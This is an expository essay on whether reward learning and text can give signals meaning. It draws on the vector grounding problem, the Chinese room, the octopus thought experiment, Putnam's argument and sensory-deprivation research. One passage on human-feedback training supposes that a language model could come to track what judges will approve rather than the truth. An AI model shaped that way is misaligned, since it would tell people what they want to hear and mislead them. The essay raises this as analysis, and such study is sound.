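A greater variety of tasks might strengthen the case that A means rain. Suppose the operator also uses a different signal to ask whether to run the garden sprinkler, and the occupant learns to use A for that decision too. Then "left is rewarded" describes only the skylight rounds, while rain explains the successes in both tasks. The more purposes a signal serves, the harder it is to describe its use without mentioning what it tracks. The meaning claim is therefore more convincing for an occupant who learns many different tasks than for the one in the skylight scene,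 though both learn by reward.

### Human feedback and language models

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to AI is *The Vector Grounding Problem* (draft 2023, published 2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. A language model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The problem is whether the vectors of a model that has learned from text alone can be about things like dogs or uranium, independently of how people interpret them.

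Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding". A word in the model could be connected to its referent in the world, to sensory images, to other words, to an understanding shared with another speaker, or to entries in a database. They argue that only the first can solve the grounding problem, except for a few words such as "and". The others connect one representation to another, which leaves unexplained how the second is connected to anything. Following teleosemantics, they set two conditions for the first kind of grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

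They think the first condition is easy to meet. People who live in the world wrote the text, and their writing reflects the world. The model is connected to uranium through those writers, as most people are. Hardly anyone has come across enriched uranium, but people who have only read about it can still talk about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because success in pre-training depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the training that follows. To turn a pre-trained model into a chatbot, developers train it further, often by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which people prefer the more accurate answer. Some of the model's internal states help it answer accurately by carrying information about the world, and the training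 keeps and strengthens those states because they carry that information. This gives them a function that involves the world and a standard of success that depends on more than words. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because a state can have the function of tracking something even if it often fails to do so.

This is close to Dretske's argument, with the judges' preferences as the reward, and it fits his view that reward gives a use to something already there. Jumbo Grindrod objected in 2024 that further training is a "relatively marginal procedure" and can hardly make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. The first half of that objection has some support, because a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and most of what a model can do comes from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they never meant to explain the model's abilities.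 A simple animal can have meaningful internal states that an impressive system lacks. Their reply works if what matters is what the training selects for, not how much training there is.

It is less clear what human feedback does select for. Judges can reward only what they believe is true. Where they share a mistaken belief, a state that tracks the belief will lead to more approval than one that tracks the facts. This is the "left pays" problem again. A model's internal state could have the function of tracking the world or of tracking what judges will accept, and these may differ often enough to matter, especially on subjects where answers are hard to check. But feedback covers a huge variety of subjects, which supports the first description, as the sprinkler did for the occupant. Developers could strengthen the case by checking answers against the world instead of asking people which one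 looks better.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case that pre-training alone could sometimes be enough. A model that has to predict legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the pieces, so training may select for states that track them. If so, prediction error can give a signal a function, just as reward can, and the occupant of Box 3 might have some meaningful signals without ever receiving a reward.

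### Objections about history and purpose

Making meaning depend on history has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. They imagine an untrained language model that, by coincidence, has exactly the same numbers inside it as a trained one. The two would give the same answers to every question, but they say only the trained model's answers could be about the world, at least until the other had some training of its own. The same would go for an occupant born by chance with a brain already wired to answer "left" to A. Dretske's supporters can say that nothing gave that newborn the job of tracking rain. Critics will think that a difference in the pasts of two otherwise identical systems is a poor reason to say that only one of them means anything.

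*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the parts of an AI system get their functions from what people now design, deploy or use the system to do, rather than from its history. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its original training task was. Whatever its parts do to help it answer is their function, even if nobody knows they do it. Similarly, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates inside it. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but on this account, forming them was still the minerals' function.

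Under this theory, pattern A would have a meaning because the operator uses the occupant to keep out the rain. But that meaning would come from the operator's use of the occupant, not from the reward. An occupant wired by hand by a surgeon would mean the same thing by A, as long as the operator used it for the same purpose. The theory also makes the meaning depend on people outside the box, so it doesn't help show that A can mean something to the person inside.

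The historical account may also count too many systems as representing things. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, pointed out that engineers tune the controllers in ordinary machines until they perform well, so the controllers' internal states have also, in a way, been selected for successful behaviour. He couldn't see the relevant difference, and perhaps there isn't one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can represent things without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. If so, it does little harm to say that an oven's controller represents the temperature, but it is also less interesting to learn that the occupant's brain represents rain.

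### Harnad's objection

Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 posed the original question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, wrote a blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, rejecting the argument. He was responding mainly to the abstract of the 2023 draft and says he only skimmed the rest.

Harnad accepts that most words get their meaning through other words. He and his colleagues found that someone who already understood about 1,000 words could learn all the others in a dictionary from the definitions. But those 1,000 words need a direct connection to the world, because otherwise every definition leads only to more meaningless symbols. A word such as "apple" has that connection for someone who can recognise apples and do things with them. A blind person can learn about colours from what sighted people say, but only because the blind person already understands enough words through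 their own experience. On this view, a language model's words have meaning only for the people who read them, not for the model. Words might have meaning for a robot that could recognise and handle things as well as people do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer part of this. If grounding the word "apple" means connecting it to a sensory image of an apple, then the image must also be connected to apples, and bringing in the senses doesn't explain that connection. Harnad could reply that he means an ability to deal with apples, which isn't another representation. But even a packing machine has a purely physical ability to sort apples from pears. To say when the machine has mistaken a pear for an apple, we need some account of what it is supposed to do, and selection is a good candidate.

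The uranium example is less effective against Harnad, who agrees that people can talk about things they have never encountered but argues that they must have encountered something. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their summary that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world. Their theory implies that this difference doesn't prevent reference, but someone who doubts the theory has no reason to accept that.

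Cojocariu (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. He argues that language can only describe grounding, not produce it, so another description doesn't solve the problem. This seems unfair to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are trying to say what grounding consists of. A theory can do that without producing grounding itself.

The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Harnad wants to know when words mean something to the system that produces them, which is close to asking when it understands them. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know when a system's internal states are about something. A model's states could be about apples even if the model doesn't understand the word "apple". Harnad remarked that Coelho Mollo and Millière seemed to be discussing something other than what he had meant.

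By Harnad's standard, the occupant of Box 2 is in a better position than a text-only model. If an automatic rain gauge replaced the operator at the window, rain would produce pattern A with no words or other mind in between. The first wire would then work like a very crude sense organ, and the skylight like a very crude limb. Harnad would presumably still object, rightly, that telling rain from dry weather through one wire is nothing like people's ability to recognise and handle things. But that objection is about how little contact the occupant has with the world. A richer set of wires would partly answer it, and reward could still teach the occupant to use them.

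## The case that reward and symbols are not enough for meaning

Connecting the person in the box to a camera and a robot would not satisfy every sceptic. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a person who handles symbols without knowing that the incoming ones come from a television camera and the outgoing ones move a robot's arms and legs. He concluded that the camera and robot would add nothing to the person's understanding. He based this on a simpler case, in which all the symbols are writing.

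### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to researchers at Yale whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they will answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't include that detail. The programs could give similar answers, and some researchers took this to mean that the programs understood the stories.

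Searle imagines himself doing the program's work by hand. He is alone in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and some instructions in English. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. The instructions tell him which characters to pass out in response to which others, and he identifies them purely by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes out "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands, but all he knows about the Chinese is that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

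The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the argument in three steps. If running the right program is enough for understanding, there is a program that would make anyone who ran it understand Chinese. The man in the room could run that program without understanding Chinese. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The occupant of Box 2 has no instructions and learns what to do from reward. Suppose the man in the Chinese room does this learning by hand as well. Instead of a rule book, he gets a blank table of Q scores and the formula for updating them. After each answer, he receives a slip marked 1 or 0 and adjusts the table. If the task is small enough, his answers eventually become reliable, although nobody has written a rule that mentions a Chinese character. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. A learning procedure is also a program,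 so the argument applies to it just as it does to a rule book. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) makes a similar observation about translation software, suggesting that systems that learn from large collections of bilingual text partly realise the Chinese room.

It makes more difference if the man can feel the reward. Suppose the people outside pass him a biscuit after each correct answer. He would soon learn that answering "squiggle" with "squoggle" brings a biscuit, so he would connect "squiggle" with something besides other symbols, but only with biscuits. Questions about hamburgers and about the weather would both mean to him that a certain answer brings a biscuit, and he would know nothing about hamburgers or weather. This is the "left pays" interpretation of pattern A, and the Chinese room is a good reason to think that the occupant of the skylight scene understands no more than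 that.

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the instructions and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions, do every step in his head and work outdoors, and still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Some critics then say that a second mind could exist in the same head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole points out that someone might ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what they had for breakfast. The answers would not be about the man in the room or express his memories or opinions. If anyone understands Chinese, it is somebody else, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that nobody understands it.

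This reply may work for a chatbot, which can keep up a personality, but it works poorly for the occupant, whose two answers about the skylight give no sign of a second mind with its own opinions. So if pattern A means anything to anyone in the box, it means something to the occupant.

Another objection to Searle is that a computer in a robot's body could learn what words mean by seeing and handling things. The skylight scene, with its crude sense organ and limb, is a simple version of this setup. Searle replies that anyone who asks for a robot has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then argues that connecting the person to a camera only sends in more symbols, or, in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), "just more Chinese".

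Defenders of the robot can say that meaning depends partly on connections outside the head, so the symbols could be about what the camera sees even if the person handling them doesn't know it. Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning. That seems fair if the question is whether a signal is about anything, but not if the question is what the signal means to the person receiving it.

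Searle thinks understanding comes from the biology of the brain, though he allows that a machine with the same causal powers could also understand. But the man in the room uses one brain for both languages, so biology alone can't explain why he understands English and not Chinese. The obvious difference is that he learned English among people who were talking about things he could see and eat. So the example doesn't rule out that the right kind of learning could give symbols meaning, and it suggests that such learning involves contact with what the symbols stand for.

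### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad's question about grounding, from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), grew out of Searle's example. *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains that Searle's argument is about understanding, which he leaves undefined, and that he aimed it at both neural networks and programs that follow explicit rules. Harnad originally raised the grounding problem only for programs that follow explicit rules, and he thought it could be solved.

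Harnad compares learning meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard for an adult but might be possible, since people have deciphered ancient languages using the languages they already knew and their knowledge of what people generally write about. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes a harder version in which the learner has no other language, as would be the case for a newborn in the box.

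Suppose a dictionary defines "up" as "the opposite of down" and "down" as "the opposite of up". A reader who understands "the opposite of" can learn how the two words are related, but not which direction each one means. A reader with no language has to look up "opposite" too, and then the words in its definition. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) notes that such a reader eventually returns to words already looked up without having learned a single meaning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same argument to ordinary text as well as to logical formulas, because words are symbols too.

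Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. "Iconic" representations are internal copies that preserve some of the shape of what reaches the senses, so drizzle and a downpour would produce similar copies. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from others. The name "rain" is grounded if it is attached to a categorical representation that reliably detects rain.

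Harnad can accept that reward helps to ground symbols. *Language Writ Large* (2024), in which he discusses grounding with the language model GPT-4, describes learning a category as learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. An animal, a child who cannot yet speak or someone marooned alone has to learn this by trial and error. But he would object to the skylight scene because the operator has already sorted the weather into two categories, which leaves the occupant nothing to learn about what makes something rain. If somebody opened the box during a storm, the occupant could not recognise rain as the thing that pattern A had indicated.

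The occupant's defenders can point out that everyone's brain receives pulses. The optic nerve delivers nothing else, and the brain has no direct access to what the pulses stand for. So if pulses couldn't carry meaning, we couldn't get meaning from sight either.

This is a good answer to anyone who objects to pulses as such, but eyes have two advantages over the first wire. Similar scenes produce similar activity in the optic nerve, and that activity changes in regular ways when people move. On the first wire, no pattern between A and B indicates drizzle, and the occupant can't influence which pattern comes next.

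### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, direct a similar argument at language models. "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. M is the set of pairs (e, i) where people can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained only to predict text is given many expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it is trained on.

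"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, but the octopus can't help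 her.

The story's prediction about what learners of this kind can do has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard was getting decent advice from language models on both the catapult and the bear. He also objected that the examples test experience more than understanding, since plenty of fluent English speakers couldn't design a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies because people keep finding new things to say. That would be true of a learner that could only repeat stored replies, but these models evidently do more.

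Bender and Koller's main argument doesn't depend on the prediction. If a word's meaning includes a link to something outside language, and the training data contain no such link, a learner can give excellent advice about coconuts without knowing which objects are coconuts. They compare this to training a model on all the Java code on a public website and then asking it to run a program. The code alone doesn't show what a computer does with it. They concede that real code often includes tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs, and that a learner that recognised these would have some of the missing information.

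Bender and Koller accept that meaning might be learned from text combined with photographs, or with records of whether a conversation succeeded. A reward that depends on the weather is a record of success, so the octopus argument counts against Box 3, where the occupant gets only text, but much less against Box 2. If somebody fed the octopus a crab each time A's catapult worked after the octopus gave advice, the octopus would be learning from more than form.

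They also appeal to research on children. In one experiment, infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room, but not from television or radio. But by their own definition, speech sounds are form. The experiment therefore suggests that infants need company even to learn form. It provides little evidence about where meaning comes from, or about learners that do learn form from recordings and text.

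Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reject the demand for direct contact with the world. They argue that existing knowledge, including what people have written down, is as good a basis for new knowledge as seeing or touching something, and that nobody has perfectly direct access to the world. This convincingly explains how a reader learns about places they have never visited, but not how the reader came to understand the words. Butcher's story has the same gap, since its occupant can read the library from the first page.

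### One reward table, several worlds

The next argument assumes that the occupant has learned the task perfectly, and is about what could make a signal refer to one thing and not another. The table below shows a Box 2 with two signals and two responses. The first three columns contain everything that happens inside the box, and the others contain three accounts of what is happening outside.

| Signal | Response | Reward | Umbrella | Car | Umbrella, swapped |
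|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 1 | Rain, take it | Red light, brake | Dry, leave it |
| A | right | 0 | Rain, leave it | Red light, accelerate | Dry, take it |
| B | left | 0 | Dry, take it | Green light, brake | Rain, leave it |
| B | right | 1 | Dry, leave it | Green light, accelerate | Rain, take it |

All three accounts fit, because the rewarded responses are the sensible ones in each. The last column shows that the problem remains even if the occupant knows the game is about rain and umbrellas. Swapping "rain" and "dry" makes no difference as long as "take it" and "leave it" are swapped too.

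The general condition is simple. Let R(s, a) be the reward for act a in state s of one world, and R′ the same for another world. Suppose there is a one-to-one matching h between the states of the two worlds and a one-to-one matching k between the acts, such that

R′(h(s), k(a)) = R(s, a)

for every state and act. Then each round in the first world has a counterpart in the second with the same signal, the same response and the same reward. If the states also come up in the same order, the two training histories are identical from the inside, and a given learner will end up in the same condition after either. Larger tables don't help by themselves. With four signals and a different paying lever for each, there are 24 ways to assign the signals to four kinds of weather, and every one of them fits.

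Hilary Putnam applied the same idea to whole languages in his model-theoretic argument. The easiest version, according to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, starts by swapping the objects in the world according to some rule π. A name that referred to an object o now refers to π(o). A predicate such as "is asleep" now applies to whatever π turns its original objects into. "Nana is asleep" was true if Nana was among the sleepers. It is now true if π(Nana) is among the things π turns the sleepers into, which happens exactly when Nana is among the sleepers. So every true sentence stays true, although "cat" may now refer to cherries. People can't rule out the new scheme by listing more true sentences, just as the occupant can't rule out traffic lights by earning more rewards.

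PhilPapers describes Putnam's argument as an attempt to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. Metaphysical realists think the world is so independent of people's theories that even an ideal theory could be false. Putnam thought this view left them unable to explain why "cat" refers to cats, and he took that as a reason to reject the view, not to conclude that words refer to nothing in particular.

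The usual reply is that causes outside the head determine reference. Pattern A refers to rain, not red lights, because rain makes the operator send it. Putnam himself had given the best-known example in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. People there who say "water" are talking about XYZ, even if their brains are just like ours. Chalmers extends this to beings whose only contact with the world is through language. Likewise, the signals in two identical boxes would refer to different things if one box were connected to the weather and the other to a traffic light. On this view, A can have a referent even though nothing inside either box determines what it is.

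Putnam answered that "cause" is a word too, so a theory that says reference depends on causes is just more theory, and someone can reinterpret it along with the rest. The philosopher David Lewis thought this misunderstood the proposal, which is that causes determine reference whether or not anyone has a theory about them. Lewis seems right about that. In *Putnam's Paradox* he also allows people to use causes in a description. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm can still mean by "beech" the trees that are the source, in the appropriate way, of their own use of the word. An adult in the box could likewise decide to call whatever causes pattern A "rain", but a newborn would first need the idea of a cause.

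The causal reply therefore refutes the claim that pattern A can't refer to anything, but it gives little support to the meaning claim. If causes fix reference, then A's reference, like the information it carries, came from the operator's wiring and not from reward. Reward can at most have given the signal a function. Even on this reply, the occupant can't find out what A refers to, however long the training lasts.

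### Can text reveal what words refer to?

Søgaard argued in his 2023 paper that raw text alone is probably enough for a learner to establish what words refer to. He reasoned that because people everywhere use language to talk about much the same world, the pattern of similarities among words should match the pattern of similarities among things.

His example is a radio learning what colour words mean. Its engineer has given it a program that finds patterns in speech and a camera with a single pixel. From years of talk radio, it learns that "violet" and "purple" appear in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in slightly different ones. This gives it a map of colour words with nearly the same shape as the camera's map of colours. It can then match one map to the other, though nobody has ever named a colour while showing it to the camera.

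A small example shows how this gets around the relabelling argument. Suppose the radio picks up three colour words, P, Q and R. Judging by their contexts, P and Q are 1 apart, Q and R are 2 apart, and P and R are 3 apart. The camera has recorded red, orange and green, with red and orange 1 apart, orange and green 2 apart, and red and green 3 apart. Of the six ways to match the words to the colours, only P with red, Q with orange and R with green preserves all the distances. If all the distances were equal, all six would. The umbrella table allowed a swap because it was symmetrical, and Søgaard argues that real language is too asymmetrical for that.

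Søgaard supported this with an experiment on two existing models, one trained on text and one on pictures. He used a few pairs of pictures and words to learn how to translate the picture model's representations into the text model's, then tested the translation on new pictures. For 68% of them, the right word was among the nearest 100 out of 79,059 candidates. A random list of 100 would include it about once in 790 tries. The result shows that the two models' representations have a lot in common, but because Søgaard started with some correct pairs, it doesn't show that a learner could align them without help. He thinks this will be possible, partly because programs can already learn to translate between languages without seeing any translated sentences. Bender and Koller had conceded that very accurate translation by that method would seem to contradict their conclusion, but said it might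 only show that translating doesn't require understanding.

Even an enormous library may not be enough to distinguish some symmetric meanings. In an online debate about meaning in language models, one participant imagined researchers from another civilisation trying to decode millions of human books with the pictures removed. They might recognise page numbers first, then arithmetic, then the formulas of physics, and use those to work out the words for "planet", "day" and eventually "summer". But left and right would be hard to tell apart, because almost everything in the books would still make sense in a mirror-image world. To tell which was which, the researchers would need a description of one of the few physical processes that differ from their mirror images.

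The box also has no equivalent of the radio's camera or of the world that the researchers can compare with the books. Søgaard noticed that the man in the Chinese room has a similar source of outside information, his sense of time. He might guess that a phrase means "morning" because it arrives only in the mornings. The occupant of the box can time the signals too. A spell of rain often lasts for hours and a red light usually for a minute or two, so an occupant who knew about both could reject the traffic-light account. A newborn knows about neither, so it has nothing to compare the timing with.

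The mathematician Max Newman raised another objection to relying on structure alone, against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If any relation may count, any collection with the right number of things has the required structure, because someone can always define relations that fit. The match between words and colours is informative only because similarity of colour is a natural relation that the camera already responds to. Lewis similarly answered Putnam that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what words mean. Søgaard's argument seems strong as an account of how text narrows down what words could refer to, but it still relies on the senses, or on nature, to supply the things that words are matched to.

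### Thinking without senses

Chalmers uses his pure thinkers, which have never been able to sense, to argue that thought doesn't require senses. He argues that such a being seems conceivable, and that what seems conceivable is possible unless something rules it out. One theory that might rule it out is that every concept is partly made of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and the evidence from psychology favours a mixed view. Another is that all thought depends on connections to the environment. This is plausible for "water", but Twin Earth gives no reason to think that judging two plus two to be four requires any such connection.

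A pure thinker, he argues, could do arithmetic, think "I exist", and use general concepts such as object, cause and truth. It could even suppose that something other than itself was causing its thoughts. It could not think about Barack Obama, because it would have no link to him. But a being that receives sentences about Obama can think about him, because his name reached it through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. People can talk about uranium they have never come across in much the same way. If this is right, not every meaningful word has to rest on the thinker's own senses.

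However, the argument doesn't strongly support the meaning claim, which is about learning. Even if a pure thinker is possible, that doesn't show it could learn to be one, because it might start out with the concepts of number and cause. Chalmers calls his case brief and inconclusive, and he offers no theory of how such a being would get its first concept.

He says that other concepts besides "red" would remain incomplete, including "loud" and "painful", concepts of bodily actions such as dancing, and perhaps the ordinary idea of space. A pure thinker could know the mathematics of space without grasping what it is like to look across a room. He compares its grasp of "red" to that of Mary, a scientist whom the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. Jackson argued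 that when she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts had left something out. Jackson later changed his mind about that conclusion.

Mary knows what "red" refers to before she leaves her room, whatever else she learns on leaving. She can already explain that ripe tomatoes are red, correct someone who calls them blue, and sort coloured cards with an instrument that measures light. Chalmers suspects that if she were an ideal reasoner, seeing red might not enable her to answer any new questions. So people who say that a learner without eyes can't know what "red" means could be claiming either that the learner doesn't know what red looks like or that the word, as the learner uses it, doesn't refer to red. The first claim is very plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it.

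Mary's case shows that a person can know what a word refers to without the matching experience, but not that someone could do this for every word at once. Mary has always had working senses. She has seen grey walls, handled books and presumably learned to speak from other people, so she has many other words to help her work out what "red" refers to.

The occupant of Box 2 has the opposite problem. After thousands of rounds, pattern A may feel like something specific, and the occupant may be able to tell it instantly from B. They know what the signal is like, if it is like anything, but have no idea what it refers to. The reward is the exception, because if the second wire produces pleasure, the occupant feels the pleasure itself and doesn't have to infer it from a symbol. "Pleasant" and "unpleasant" may be the only concepts that someone in the box can understand as well as anyone outside.

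## What deprived people and animals can and cannot learn

No one has grown up in anything like the box, so nobody can directly check Chalmers's claim that a person without any working sense would never learn to think. The philosophers George and Kind (2005), replying to a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, thought existing evidence probably settles the matter. Children who grow up with very little stimulation suffer lasting mental damage, so a person with none would presumably have no mental life of the familiar kind. One of their examples was Genie, an American girl whose father kept her isolated in a room for most of her first thirteen years.

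Genie could see, hear and feel, though. She also went hungry, her father beat her, and hardly anyone spoke to her, so her case can't show which of these did the damage. Other real cases have the same problem, because the people or animals were deprived of several things at once or still had a good deal of experience. What we can learn about the box from each case depends on what experience remained.

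### Seeing without moving

The occupant under the skylight can't affect which pattern comes next. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested something similar in 1963 with ten pairs of kittens. The kittens lived in the dark except for three hours a day on a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements pulled the other, which sat in a basket, along a matching path. Both saw much the same moving scene, but only the walker caused the movement. Held and Hein then put each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and a long drop beneath the other. The walkers chose the shallow side, while the passengers showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

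Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to learn to use what they see. In a follow-up in 1970, they and a colleague had each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other open. Each kitten then passed the cliff test using the eye it had walked with and failed using the other. General fearfulness can't explain the difference, because the same kitten both passed and failed.

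Other laboratories had trouble repeating the 1963 result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had paid less attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one, while kittens that had as much light but less to interest them did not. The one-eye experiment doesn't rule out Walk's explanation, since a kitten might pay less attention whenever it is riding.

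Held's work on human adults was also challenged. He had found that people wearing prisms, which shift everything they see to one side, adapted if they walked about but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other researchers then found that people could adapt when moved passively, and some found that they could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, researchers generally thought that moving oneself helps but is not essential.

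The kittens with the toy cars learned about depth without steering anything. This weakens one objection to the box, which rests on Choe and Bhamidipati's view that an agent must act to learn what its signals mean. But the kittens were still much less passive than the occupant, because they could turn their eyes and heads towards the cars. They also saw whole scenes, whereas the occupant receives two patterns of pulses.

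### Raised among stripes

In a normal cat, most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges at a particular angle, and together the cells cover every angle. Blakemore and Cooper tested whether this depends on what a kitten sees in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (1970). They kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one was in a cylinder painted with vertical black and white stripes and the other was in a cylinder with horizontal ones.

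*Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* (Blakemore and Mitchell, 1973) describes two kittens that had each spent almost 300 hours looking at stripes by the age of five months, one in a cylinder with vertical stripes and the other in a cylinder with horizontal stripes. Neither kitten had any cells in its visual cortex that responded to the angle it had not seen, and nearly all its cells preferred an angle within 45 degrees of its own stripes. Each kitten would also play with a moving stick only when the stick was held at the same angle as the stripes it had seen.

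Later work found a less dramatic effect. Tanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*, point out that a repetition in 1975 failed to reproduce the result with statistical significance. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles, so sampling too few places can easily give misleading results. To avoid this, Stryker, Sherk and colleagues (1978), in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex*, recorded at regular intervals in nine cats. They also used a computer to measure each cell's preferred angle, and did not know during the recordings which lines a cat had seen. In cats that had seen a single angle with both eyes, an unusually small share of cells preferred any angle, but those that did tended to prefer the one the cat had seen.

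Newer methods can photograph activity across a whole patch of cortex. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) compares results from these methods. One group found that the angle a kitten had seen took up roughly 60% more cortex than usual, though the cortex still responded to every angle. Tanaka's group found a three- to six-fold excess in kittens that wore image-stretching goggles all day. The original claim that cells for the unseen angle vanish altogether was probably wrong, but almost everyone now agrees that the stripes affect the cortex.

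Researchers still disagree about how a kitten's visual cortex changes when the kitten doesn't see lines at a particular angle. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* describes two possibilities. Cells tuned to the missing angle may respond less and less without changing their preference, or they may come to prefer the angle the kitten sees. There is evidence for both.

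On either explanation, a newborn's brain does not stay ready to learn without patterned input. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* reports that kittens that see nothing for their first three weeks still develop normal maps of angles in the cortex, but that the maps deteriorate if the deprivation goes on longer. In one experiment on kittens deprived of sight in both eyes, 62 of 150 cells in the visual cortex did not respond to anything the researchers showed the kittens. Tanaka and colleagues found that how much two weeks of wearing goggles changed a kitten's cortex depended on its age at the start. If the operator spent ten years on A and B and then connected a camera, the occupant might no longer be able to make much use of it.

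However, cortex deprived of its usual input can take on other functions. In people born blind, parts of what would normally be visual cortex respond to touch and language. The occupant's brain might likewise use spare cortex to process signals from the wires, but two patterns would require very little processing.

The stripe experiments also bear on Burfoot's argument that reward does not train perception. The kittens' brains adapted to the stripes even though nobody rewarded the kittens for looking at them. Hunt and colleagues trained three kinds of learning program on images altered to imitate six abnormal upbringings, including striped cylinders and a covered eye. Without any reward, the programs learned to encode each image using few active units, and they reproduced the main changes seen in real cats. This shows that learning from the input alone could be enough to produce those changes,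 though a brain may not work the way the programs do.

### Romanian orphanages

No one has deliberately deprived children in this way. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Romania, where thousands of children were living in state institutions when the communist government fell in 1989. British families adopted some of them, and researchers have followed these adoptees into adulthood. According to *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (2020), they had entered the institutions in their first weeks of life and stayed for between two weeks and 43 months. They often had too little to eat, spent their days in cots, and had few toys and little contact with adults.

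Most of the children were far behind when they reached Britain. Many had largely caught up by age six, but a substantial minority still had serious problems, including traits resembling autism and a lack of normal wariness with strangers. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025), and those who had stayed longer did markedly worse.

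One weakness of adoption studies is that families may choose healthier children or take them sooner. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this by assigning children at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own parents.

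In 2007, Charles Nelson and colleagues reported that at four and a half, the average IQ was 73 among children assigned to stay in institutions, 81 among those assigned to foster care and 109 among those raised at home. The 8-point benefit of foster care is about half a standard deviation, which is large for an intervention of this kind, but the foster group was still 28 points behind the children raised at home. Staying in an institution may lower IQ by more than this comparison suggests, because the researchers did not prevent anyone from leaving and many children in the institutional group later moved to families.

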